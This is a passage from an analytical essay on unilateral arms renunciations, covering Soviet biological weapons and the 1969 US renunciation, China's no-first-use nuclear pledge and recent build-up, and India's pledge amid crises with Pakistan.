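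Soviet officials were also convinced that the Americans were cheating because that was what they would have done, according to Wellerstein's account of a talk that Leitenberg gave in 2012. They read American publications by Soviet standards too. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article about possible weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas notes that a similar article in a Soviet military journal would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea. In the United States it might mean only that an editor had found it interesting.

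Some of the disbelief was useful to the people who spread it. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings where they heard that the United States had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union therefore needed one. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Military intelligence regularly exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects. Its directors had access to raw reports and probably knew the truth, but didn't necessarily pass it on. According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never located a site for the supposed American work.

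Many Soviet officials did not think the United States had disarmed, which complicates the critics' picture of exploitation. In Jervis's games, a state takes advantage of a rival that has disarmed. These officials saw no American restraint to exploit or reciprocate, so the renunciation had little chance of leading the Soviet Union to follow.

### The American disinformation operation

The American government gave the Soviet Union more reason for disbelief by lying. From 1965 the Army and the FBI fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the president announced in November 1969 that the offensive biological programme would end, according to Leitenberg, they used a double agent to send messages saying that it was secretly continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by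 the middle of that year. Wellerstein notes that the government could still hardly tell the Soviet Union that part of its intelligence was invented, and that nobody there would have believed it.

Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever in deceiving the Soviets. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 book, called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Bangor Daily News quotes a stronger claim, that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme.

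Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and managers of the programme. He had also seen Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, none of which mentioned the disinformation.

The documents are weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years earlier, because officials arguing in 1986 about what to do with the programme had little reason to discuss why their predecessors had enlarged it. The interviews are better evidence, but the Soviet Union kept the programme so secret that very few people knew how the leadership had decided. The timing does not rule out the deception as a cause, since the false messages were still arriving when Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote his memorandum. The statements of 2012 and 2014 can also be reconciled, because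 false reports could have led the military to make more anthrax without being the reason it kept biological weapons at all.

On balance, Leitenberg's later view seems right about the main decision. Ovchinnikov had his own reasons for wanting the money, and Soviet intelligence exaggerated American strength without American help. If the deception did harm, the harm came from the lie and not from the renunciation, since a government can give up a weapon without telling its enemy that it is still making it. The lie also damaged some of the credibility that the White House was trying to earn, and the Army and the FBI were responsible for that.

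### Which countries the weapons could reach

The Soviet military fitted sprayers to medium bombers and put bomblets inside air-dropped munitions. Leitenberg concludes that neither system could reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. He finds no evidence of an intercontinental missile with a biological warhead. The weapons therefore threatened America's European allies, China, and the American forces stationed in Europe.

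*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) gives a different account. Alibek writes that at a meeting at army headquarters in 1988, a general told him the leadership had decided to arm SS-18 missiles with disease agents. The SS-18 was a giant intercontinental missile that carried ten warheads. He says participants at later meetings discussed New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago as targets. He also writes that the Soviet Union had adapted single-warhead missiles for biological weapons by the 1970s.

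Wellerstein recorded Leitenberg as saying that Alibek is right about some things and wrong about others. Leitenberg thought the Soviets worked on an SS-18 system, but that it came to nothing. The 2012 book says they never completed or tested one. Much of Alibek's account of 1988 is compatible with this, because he describes an order and production calculations rather than a finished weapon. He also admits that Biopreparat paid little attention to how the military would deploy its products. But his claim about the earlier single-warhead missiles directly contradicts the book, and no other evidence for it has appeared.

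Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, finds it hard to believe that such a massive programme had such limited military capabilities. He points out that Leitenberg and Zilinskas could describe only two weapons in any detail, and that almost nothing is known about how the Soviet military planned to use them. The programme was so secret that it could have hidden missiles as well as laboratories. But biologists had promoted it to the leadership largely as a way of funding biology, so it might well have produced more pathogens than usable weapons.

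Even the intended enemy is uncertain. Many of the scientists interviewed thought it was China, with which the Soviet Union had fought border clashes in 1969, but none of them had the clearance to see war plans. According to Wellerstein's notes on the 2012 talk, the Soviets apparently weren't planning to use the weapons on the Chinese.

If Leitenberg is right about range, the expansion added little to the direct danger to American cities, which Soviet nuclear missiles could already destroy, but it did add to the danger in Europe. Zilinskas suggests that in a war where the use of nuclear weapons was restricted, Soviet forces might have used germs to sicken the defenders of ports and airfields while leaving the facilities intact. That would have hurt American troops and allies badly. Range also matters less for a contagious disease, because travellers could have carried smallpox from Europe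 to the United States. No such attack happened, and the people the programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens.

### The Sverdlovsk accident and American biodefence

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it. At least 68 people died. The military closed the plant soon afterwards and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

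The United States concluded that the anthrax had come from a biological weapons facility, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. Soviet and Russian officials kept denying it for years. As late as 1998, General Valentin Yevstigneyev, the former head of the programme's military side, told a Russian newspaper that his computer analysis pointed to sabotage by someone trying to discredit the laboratory.

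Sverdlovsk was a clear warning to strengthen defences, but the defensive research that Nixon had kept offered little protection. Laird had planned to cut its budget, and cancer scientists took over some of the old laboratories. Zilinskas judges that all the NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States vaccinated only about 150,000 of its troops against anthrax, a minority of the force it had sent. Alibek still considered defences dangerously inadequate in 1999. Spending rose sharply only after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

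This neglect, which the renunciation did not require, was probably the most harmful part of the American policy. Defences might have worked quite well. If the Soviet stockpile of 1990 contained no genetically engineered strains, existing vaccines and antibiotics could have protected people against much of it, provided the government had enough of them and recognised an attack in time.

The United States never resumed making biological weapons, and for most of the period it did not know enough to justify doing so. Leitenberg and Zilinskas rate American intelligence on the Soviet programme as meagre and often of dubious value in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s. Resuming production would also have meant leaving the convention, after which the United States could no longer have accused the Soviet Union of breaking it. The military had little to gain, because nuclear weapons still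 deterred a large attack, as Laird had argued in 1969.

Good evidence of the programme arrived only in late 1989, when Pasechnik defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union was in crisis, and pressure looked more promising than an arms race. American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. Leitenberg thinks President George H. W. Bush should have confronted him with the intelligence showing that he was lying.

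The pressure worked better on Gorbachev's successor, Boris Yeltsin, who in 1992 admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. American and European aid then opened the Biopreparat and agricultural sites and helped convert them to civilian work, but the military laboratories remained closed to outsiders.

### What an American arsenal would have changed

If the United States had kept its offensive weapons programme, it would have had more scientists who understood such weapons, and they might have recognised signs of the Soviet programme earlier. It could also have offered to give up its arsenal in exchange for inspections.

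The history of chemical weapons suggests that the trade would have taken a long time. The United States kept its chemical arsenal after 1969, yet the Soviet Union did not accept a global chemical ban with inspections until its final years, and governments signed the treaty in 1993. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that in 2022, despite the treaty's inspections, the State Department judged that Russia retained an undeclared chemical weapons programme.

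Deterrence is a less convincing reason to have kept the weapons. The Soviet programme had coexisted with an American one for decades before 1969, and Soviet officials had cited the American weapons as a reason to have their own. Leitenberg says that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the older American programme, and that the Soviets copied American munitions from published reports. A continuing American programme would have given them more to copy and made Ovchinnikov's warnings about the Pentagon true.

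The convention was a modest gain that also has to be counted. It did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating, but it made the cheating illegal, which gave Western governments grounds for their demands in 1990. Wellerstein remarks that the violation became a serious diplomatic problem for the reforming leaders who inherited it. The United States might have obtained the treaty without renouncing first, but the renunciation removed the main American reason to resist it. Losing the small chance that an arsenal would have secured inspections does not look like a large loss by comparison.

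### Russian compliance today

Russia once admitted that the Soviet programme was offensive, but under Vladimir Putin it has returned to the position that the research was only defensive. In 2012 Putin wrote that future weapons would include "genetic" ones, and his defence minister promised to develop the kinds of weapons Putin had listed. Zilinskas and Leitenberg regard the statement as ominous, since it is hard to imagine a genetic weapon that the convention would allow.

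The US State Department found in 2022 that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to comply with their commitments under the convention. The US State Department (2025) examined Russia again in its annual report, alongside China, North Korea and Iran. Outside researchers have been more cautious. Leitenberg said in 2014 that there was no way of knowing whether the closed laboratories still did offensive work. He and Zilinskas had earlier acknowledged that the situation might be better than people feared.

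Recent reports have added more suspicion than proof. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* links a closed island facility to an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions over bioweapon research* (2026) describes a death connected with work on plague. Such a death could also occur in defensive research. In 1937 a Soviet scientist, Abram Berlin, infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine, and he and two other people died.

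Giordano notes in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* that European governments say the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was killed with epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs. They have treated this as a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins too. The same overlap between chemical and biological weapons troubled American officials when they argued about botulinum in 1970.

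In September 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, in turn accused several countries of carrying out suspicious military biological work abroad under the pretext of peaceful cooperation. According to *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he also called for new arrangements under the convention to assess scientific advances and examine relevant research, though opening the three military laboratories would be a more persuasive start.

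## China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first

On 16 October 1964 China exploded its first atomic bomb, and on the same day its government promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The promise still stands. Unlike the United States when it renounced biological weapons, China destroyed nothing and remained free to build as many bombs as it liked, giving up only the option of using them first.

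A promise of this kind is unusual under the five-part account. It involves almost no rebuilding time, since a government can withdraw or break its pledge in a day. The loss comes earlier, if an enemy believes the pledge and starts a conventional war that fear of nuclear weapons would otherwise have prevented. An enemy that doubts the pledge stays afraid, so the state loses little by making it, but the pledge also does little to calm that enemy. The state benefits most if neutral governments believe the pledge and its enemies do not.

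### The promise of 1964

China declared in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that it would "never at any time and under any circumstances" be the first to use nuclear weapons. Unlike India's later pledge, this one has no exception for chemical or biological attacks. But it rules out only use, so China could threaten a nuclear-armed enemy with a first strike and still claim to have kept its word, as long as it didn't carry out the threat.

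The government gave political reasons. It accused the United States of nuclear blackmail and complained that American submarines with nuclear missiles were prowling the Taiwan Strait. It wanted to break the nuclear powers' monopoly as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, and it argued that people, not weapons, decide wars. It also proposed a world summit that would begin with an agreement by the nuclear powers not to use the weapons against non-nuclear countries or one another.

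Much of this was propaganda, but it matched what Chinese leaders seem to have believed. Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, found that Mao Zedong and the later leader Deng Xiaoping saw nuclear weapons as tools for deterring nuclear attack and resisting coercion, and probably for nothing else.

The government also had a more practical reason, which it did not mention. China had tested one device and had no missile that could reach the American mainland, and would not have one until the early 1980s. President Lyndon Johnson said in his *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device* (1964) that nobody should overestimate the test's military significance. A Chinese first strike would have been suicidal. American officials had also discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, so China had good reason to look harmless.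 China barely had the option it renounced, so the selection effect is very strong here.

### A small force for retaliation

The pledge left China dependent on a second-strike force. Fravel and Medeiros call China's strategy "assured retaliation", in which a small number of surviving weapons would threaten enough damage to deter an attacker. For three decades China's forces were badly suited to this. China had about 75 warheads and some tens of aircraft bombs in the mid-1970s, and perhaps 151 warheads in 1985. Crews had to roll most of the missiles out of caves, stand them upright and fill them with liquid fuel before firing. The DF-5, the first Chinese missile that could reach Washington or Moscow, sat in a fixed silo, and China reportedly had only four of them in the early 1990s. The bombers had no shelters, and the country's one missile submarine had never gone on patrol. China also had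 no system to warn of incoming missiles.

Fravel and Medeiros offer two explanations. They found no evidence that Mao or Deng had views on what a credible deterrent required in practice, and for decades nobody questioned the leaders' opinions. The Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 also left the armed forces without the expertise to work out a nuclear strategy.

The pledge did not cause this weakness, and China had enough nuclear material for a larger arsenal. But the weakness made the pledge riskier, because an enemy that struck China first might have destroyed nearly all of its weapons. Dropping the pledge would not have helped much. Seventy-five warheads could not have disarmed either superpower, so a Chinese first strike would have provoked retaliation. China's protection was the attacker's doubt about whether it had found every weapon, which the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang calls "first-strike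 uncertainty".

*Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) draws on Chinese military writings and interviews with Chinese experts. Chinese military manuals describe only one nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after the enemy has used nuclear weapons. China also stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Separate storage makes an accidental or unauthorised launch less likely. China would also have to move and fit the warheads before any first strike, and foreign intelligence might notice.

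### The 1969 border crisis

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and the two armies fought there again two weeks later. In August, after another clash in Xinjiang, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. American intelligence believed the Soviets were asking their own allies similar questions. China agreed to border talks, and in October its leaders left Beijing because they feared the talks were cover for an attack.

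The attack that Soviet officials were discussing need not have been nuclear. If Soviet aircraft had destroyed the Chinese sites with conventional bombs, the pledge, read literally, would have forbidden a nuclear reply. Critics can therefore argue that the pledge left China's arsenal exposed to the kind of attack its enemy was considering.

A threat to strike first would probably have made things worse for China. In 1969 it could not hit Moscow, and its bombers could reach Soviet targets only in the Far East. Announcing that it might use those few weapons first would have strengthened the Soviet case for destroying them immediately. There is no good evidence that Soviet officials were counting on the pledge. They probably held back because they could not be sure of finding every weapon, because the United States disapproved, and because they did not want a long war with the enormous army that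 China relied on in place of a nuclear threat.

Soviet threats did push China back to negotiations. China was vulnerable to this pressure because its arsenal was small and exposed, and it would have been so with or without the pledge. Even after the overt threats of that summer, its leaders did not hurry to build a larger arsenal, and Fravel and Medeiros point out that China failed to develop a robust deterrent against the Soviet Union.

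### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would be a harder test of the pledge, because China might want to threaten nuclear use to keep the United States out or to rescue a failing invasion. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025), a study for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviews the Chinese debate. Some critics say the pledge has not improved China's security and would leave it "in a very passive position" over Taiwan. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired general who reports these criticisms, disagrees with them and says they remain a minority view.

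The usual reply is that China gives up little by making the pledge because its conventional forces are strong. It now has many conventional missiles that could strike ships and airfields around Taiwan. If these can keep American forces at a distance, a nuclear threat adds little. China might even benefit if neither side used nuclear weapons, since it would be fighting close to home. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) interprets China's investment in non-nuclear forces as a sign that its leaders want to keep the threshold for nuclear use high.

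This also explains why China has gained less from the pledge than it might have hoped. It presents itself as the responsible nuclear state and has repeatedly invited the other nuclear powers to make the same promise, including through a draft treaty in 1994 and another initiative in 2024. But the United States would be giving up something worth much more, because its Asian allies rely partly on the possibility that it would use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional attack. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the Chinese nuclear expert Tong Zhao suggests asking Beijing how it would address the fear that an American pledge might embolden it to attack those allies.

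If China were losing the conventional war, its substitute for nuclear first use would be failing just when China needed it. Even then, using nuclear weapons first might not help. Song Minghang, a Chinese graduate student whose work Cheng discusses, concluded that if China struck the United States first, missile defences would stop all but a few of the missiles. He recommended, on practical grounds, that China keep its pledge. Chinese writers also think that Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine only partly succeeded.

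However, leaders who expect to lose power may not reason this way. The Pentagon judged in 2024 that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist regime's survival. Song himself wrote that any country facing a threat to its existence would abandon its doctrine. China can probably break its pledge in the worst case, so it gives up less by making the pledge, and other countries benefit less from it.

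### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2017 that an American conventional campaign could strain the pledge even if the United States did not intend to start a nuclear war. To protect its ships and bases, the United States would want to destroy Chinese missile launchers, submarines, radars and command posts, some of which also serve China's nuclear forces. As the losses mounted, Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was disarming them. The pledge would require them to wait, and by waiting they might lose the ability to retaliate.

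China's own choice of weapons makes this more likely. The DF-26 missile can reach American bases in the western Pacific and can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and colleagues think it has completely replaced an older missile in the regional nuclear role. An American commander who ordered an attack on a DF-26 unit might not know which kind of warhead it had.

According to Cunningham and Fravel, most Chinese strategists worried little about nuclear war. They thought neither side would care enough about the stakes to risk it, and they dismissed the possibility that conventional attacks would accidentally damage China's nuclear forces. China had been planning for at least a decade to protect those forces from conventional weapons.

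China has left some doubt about whether the pledge would always apply. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces. A 2004 Chinese military text goes further, listing attacks on nuclear and energy infrastructure, attacks on major cities and threats to the regime as possible reasons for "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", which seems to mean making nuclear threats. The same text explicitly gives the no-first-use policy priority. Cheng notes that the analyst Gregory Kulacki thinks lowering the threshold may be a bluff to discourage conventional attacks.

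The ambiguity restores some of the deterrence that the pledge gives up, because an American president has to consider that bombing a nuclear missile base might bring a nuclear reply. But Cunningham and Fravel warned that this could backfire. If the United States suspected that China would drop the pledge in a crisis, it would have more reason to plan conventional strikes to destroy Chinese nuclear weapons early. China might then end up in the arms race it had hoped to avoid.

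The pledge could harm China most if an enemy used conventional weapons to attack its nuclear forces. Conventional forces can substitute for nuclear threats in a battle over an island, but they cannot replace a second-strike force that the enemy is destroying. China can reduce this danger while keeping the pledge by making its weapons harder to find or reach. Its three new silo fields, for example, are too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles to reach.

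### The Soviet pledge of 1982

Sceptics say China's pledge matters little, because no inspector can verify a promise about what a government will do in a future war. The best-known precedent supports them. In June 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, pledged in a message to the United Nations that his country would not use nuclear weapons first, while his government was secretly breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. After the Cold War, Western researchers read East German military records and found that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had kept planning for early and heavy nuclear use in Europe. Russia abandoned the pledge in 1993.

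Some of the evidence against the Soviet pledge is weaker than it looks. A famous Polish map shows Soviet nuclear strikes on Western Europe, but it comes from a 1979 exercise, three years before the pledge, and in its scenario NATO had used nuclear weapons first. The East German records are stronger evidence because they cover the 1980s. But an army can rehearse firing first, on the assumption that the enemy is about to fire, without its political leaders having decided to do it. The records show that the pledge had not changed military planning very much, but not what Soviet leaders would have done in a war.

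The Soviet Union gave up little when it promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, because the Warsaw Pact had more tanks and troops in Europe than NATO did. NATO refused to make the same promise because it relied on the threat of first use to offset its weakness on the ground. By 1993 Russia had lost its allies and much of its army, so it had more reason to want the option of using nuclear weapons first, and it dropped the pledge.

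Cheng reports that Chinese defenders of no-first-use also cite Russia, arguing that dropping its pledge did not stop NATO from expanding. The argument is weak, because a nuclear threat might deter an attack without preventing neighbouring countries from joining an alliance. A better lesson from the Russian case is that a no-first-use pledge is likely to last as long as the state making it has good conventional forces. On that basis, China's pledge should be fairly secure in peacetime and much less so in a war that China is losing.

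### What outsiders can observe

Defenders of the pledge reply that outsiders can watch how a state arms and trains its forces. A country that meant to strike first would probably keep warheads on its missiles, hold more forces on alert and practise launches that did not follow a nuclear attack. It might also stop repeating the promise. Cheng checked whether China showed signs like these.

The evidence on China's forces has become more worrying. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads, about 5% of its stockpile, with its operational forces by January 2026, compared with 24 a year earlier. They consider the figure very uncertain. Some missile units now take turns at high alert. The exercises are more reassuring. According to Cheng, Tong Zhao found that Chinese missile units train on the assumption that an enemy has already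 used nuclear weapons, and practise in simulated radioactive contamination.

Foreign analysts read China's official statements on the pledge closely. A 2013 Chinese defence paper caused alarm abroad by leaving it out. Yao Yunzhu, a retired general, explained that the paper had a new format and that the policy had not changed. Later papers restored the pledge.

This evidence helps distinguish the Chinese pledge from the Soviet one. The Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads ready to fire, whereas China has kept most of its own in storage. But the most damaging evidence against the Soviet pledge came from secret exercise records, which outsiders saw only after East Germany had collapsed, and foreign analysts may not be seeing the Chinese equivalents. Peacetime storage is also better evidence about the risk of a surprise attack than about the risk in a long war. Kristensen and colleagues expect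 that a nuclear attack on China would follow a period of tension, which would give China time to fit its warheads to its missiles. China would also have time to do this if it were preparing to strike first.

The evidence will get harder to interpret as China moves towards launching on warning, which means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. The Pentagon says Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre three to four minutes later. A country can launch on warning and still keep a no-first-use pledge, because the enemy has already fired. But missiles that can launch within minutes are equally ready for a first strike, so observers can no longer infer a state's policy from its missiles' readiness. If China launched in response to a false alarm, it would break its pledge while believing it was retaliating.

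For now, domestic politics may restrain China as much as doctrine does. Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers, including the leaders of the missile force. Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

### The build-up and the 2025 white paper

In November 2025 China published its first white paper on arms control in twenty years, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It repeats the no-first-use pledge and the claim that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, notes that the white paper gives no force size, ceiling or means of verification. According to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), the government acknowledges that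 it is improving early warning and rapid response but does not confirm that it wants to launch on warning.

In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) sympathetically interprets China as believing that openness about its intentions matters more than openness about the number and location of its weapons, because an enemy could use those details to find and destroy a small force. The worry is reasonable for a state that promises to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, but the secrecy means other governments must take China's intentions largely on trust.

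China has built about 350 new missile silos, 320 of them in the three desert fields. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports the Pentagon's finding that China had put missiles in about 100 of these. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though it may still have happened. Their estimate of about 620 Chinese warheads includes as many as 160 assigned to the new silos, so up to a quarter of the total depends on missiles that outside researchers have not seen arrive.

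The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it reported in December 2025 that production had slowed. Earlier American forecasts were often too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. Even 1,500 warheads, the highest recent projection for 2035, would be less than half the present American stockpile.

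### Whether restraint made the build-up necessary

In a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel predicted that China would keep its second-strike strategy and was unlikely to enlarge its arsenal dramatically. The first prediction has held so far, but the second was badly wrong.

According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Tong Zhao believes that China built up its arsenal largely because its leaders were convinced that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. If they are right, keeping a small arsenal harmed China by encouraging its rival to be more assertive. But they may be mistaken about American motives, since the United States developed missile defences and long-range conventional weapons for several reasons and might well have built them whatever China did.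 Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, describe a rivalry in which conventional and nuclear forces on both sides have become hard to separate.

Any harm China suffered from its restraint could have come from the pledge or from keeping its arsenal small, and it has abandoned only the small arsenal. The pledge may even have made a larger arsenal necessary. In a hypothetical case, an American attack would destroy 90% of China's warheads, and missile defences would stop half of any warheads China fired. Out of 200 warheads, 20 would survive the attack and ten would reach their targets. If China fired all 200 first, 100 would reach their targets. To deliver 100 in retaliation, it would need 2,000. A state that takes its pledge seriously may therefore have to spend more on its weapons than one willing to strike first.

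The pledge can't explain the whole build-up. The Pentagon thinks China is probably also seeking low-yield warheads, which are more useful for limited strikes than for the retaliation Mao and Deng had in mind. Cheng thinks China probably wants them partly to deter the United States from using similar weapons and partly to have more freedom of action over Taiwan.

Keeping a small arsenal saved China money for about fifty years and did not prevent a rapid expansion when its leaders changed their minds. The Pentagon estimates that the stockpile grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2024. China could expand this fast because it still had plutonium and enriched uranium from earlier decades, a useful hedge even if nobody had planned it. Kristensen and colleagues think the existing material could support roughly 1,000 warheads. Going much beyond that would take longer because China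 would have to produce more material.

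## India's no-first-use pledge and its conflicts with Pakistan

India, like China, has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Since making the pledge, it has repeatedly fought limited conflicts with Pakistan, a nuclear-armed neighbour that refuses to make the same one. Estimates of how much the pledge disadvantages China depend mostly on guesses about a future war, but India's past crises provide a record of what its leaders felt unable to do and why.

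### From the 1998 tests to the 2003 doctrine

In 1994 India proposed that it and Pakistan promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan did not agree. In May 1998 India carried out five nuclear tests, and Pakistan tested its own weapons within weeks. *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, a government paper for parliament, said India was still ready to discuss a no-first-use agreement with Pakistan or any other country. Over the following year the government began to describe no-first-use as India's own policy, whatever Pakistan did, which turned its offer of a mutual agreement into a unilateral renunciation.

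A semi-official advisory board wrote a draft doctrine, which the government released in August 1999. Under the draft, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, India would not be "the first to initiate a nuclear strike" but would answer one with "punitive retaliation". The board also wanted strong conventional forces, to make both conventional and nuclear war less likely, and an international treaty banning first use. In *Indian Nuclear Doctrine*, a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva two days after the release, Pakistan's ambassador, Akram (1999), described the draft as the start of a dangerous new build-up.

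Indian ministers disowned the draft too, but the official doctrine of January 2003 largely followed it, according to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016). In two important changes, the Prime Minister's Office (2003) announced that retaliation would be "massive" and that India might also use nuclear weapons after a major biological or chemical attack. India would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, including forces that have crossed into Pakistan.

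The exception for chemical and biological attacks makes India's pledge weaker than China's. India made the exception because it had joined the treaties banning both kinds of weapons and was destroying its chemical stocks, so nuclear weapons were its only alternative to a conventional reply. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, by contrast, the United States still had chemical weapons to answer a biological attack. But a strict version of the treaty that the advisory board wanted would have forbidden India's exception.

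### Pakistan's refusal to make the same promise

*Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by the former Indian diplomat Sood (2026), explains that Pakistan believes its conventional forces are weaker than India's and treats nuclear weapons as an equaliser. NATO refused to renounce first use in the 1980s for much the same reason. Pakistan calls its policy "full spectrum deterrence", under which its nuclear weapons are supposed to deter everything from a battlefield defeat to a nuclear attack. Pakistan is deliberately vague about what would make it use them.

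In 2011 Pakistan announced a test of the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 70 kilometres. It was responding to Cold Start, an Indian army plan for quick, limited attacks into Pakistan without weeks of mobilisation. Pakistan could fire the Nasr at Indian tanks that had crossed into Pakistan. The political scientists Clary and Narang report that satellite images strongly suggest Pakistan keeps the missiles in garrisons near the border.

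The Nasr, Pakistan's short-range nuclear missile, exposes a weakness in India's doctrine. If Pakistan used it to destroy an Indian armoured column on Pakistani soil, India would have to retaliate massively or abandon its threat to do so. Many analysts doubt that an Indian prime minister would kill millions of Pakistani civilians in reply to an attack on soldiers. The weakness comes from the threat of "massive" retaliation, although it is sometimes treated as an argument against no-first-use. India could return to the "punitive" retaliation of its 1999 draft doctrine and keep the pledge.

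### What the pledge might cost

Critics of the pledge argue that it makes Pakistan's strategy safer. In their view, Pakistan's army can sponsor militants knowing that India will not threaten nuclear war over them. If Indian troops cross the border in response, Pakistan can threaten to use a nuclear weapon early, and can get one ready without expecting India to strike first. Militant violence killed more than 30,000 civilians and security personnel in India in the three decades to 2018, and India holds Pakistan largely responsible.

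One reply is that nobody would believe an Indian threat to use nuclear weapons against militants. They operate in small groups that offer few targets worth a nuclear weapon, and Pakistan denies directing them. India would have to threaten Pakistani cities over an attack by a handful of gunmen, and Pakistan could destroy Indian cities in return. The weapon's value in such a crisis is therefore close to zero in the five-part account, even before subtracting the value of a substitute.

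The other reply concerns pre-emption, striking first because the enemy seems about to strike. If India reserved the right to go first, Pakistan would worry in every crisis about losing its weapons on the ground. It would have reason to move them early, and perhaps to fire them early. India would see the movement and have more reason to strike, so either government could attack mainly because it expected the other to.

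The timing also counts against the critics. Pakistan-backed militancy was already a serious problem for India by the end of the 1980s, about a decade before the pledge. In the early 1990s Indian intelligence analysts concluded that Pakistan's nuclear capability would let it continue the fighting in Kashmir, because India could no longer safely threaten a conventional war. They were describing an effect of Pakistan's weapons, and India could not remove that effect by changing its own promises.

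### Kargil, the 2001–02 standoff and Mumbai

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near Kargil that overlook the road to Ladakh. Pakistan at first claimed they were Kashmiri militants. India attacked uphill and used aircraft, but the government forbade its pilots to cross the line. By 26 July Indian forces had cleared the intruders from the heights.

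India accepted a harder fight in the 1999 Kargil war because it wanted to avoid a wider war and keep foreign governments on its side. Reserving the right to use nuclear weapons first would not have helped with either aim. India was not going to use them on its own territory, and threatening Pakistani cities would have lost it the sympathy that led the United States to press Pakistan to withdraw. Pakistan's planners may have counted on Indian restraint, but Pakistan had just tested its own nuclear weapons, which gave them enough reason to expect restraint even without the pledge.

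The critics have better evidence in the standoff of 2001–02. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its whole army for the first time in thirty years and kept it near the border for months, but never attacked. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, said in June 2002 that India's hesitation proved there was a strategic balance. That December he said he had warned Indian leaders not to expect a conventional war if they invaded, and boasted that Pakistan had won without fighting.

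Pakistan's nuclear weapons may well have helped to stop India, as Musharraf claimed. They would have been just as dangerous to an invading army if India had never made its pledge, and perhaps more dangerous, because Pakistan would have faced a possible nuclear first strike as well as a mobilised army.

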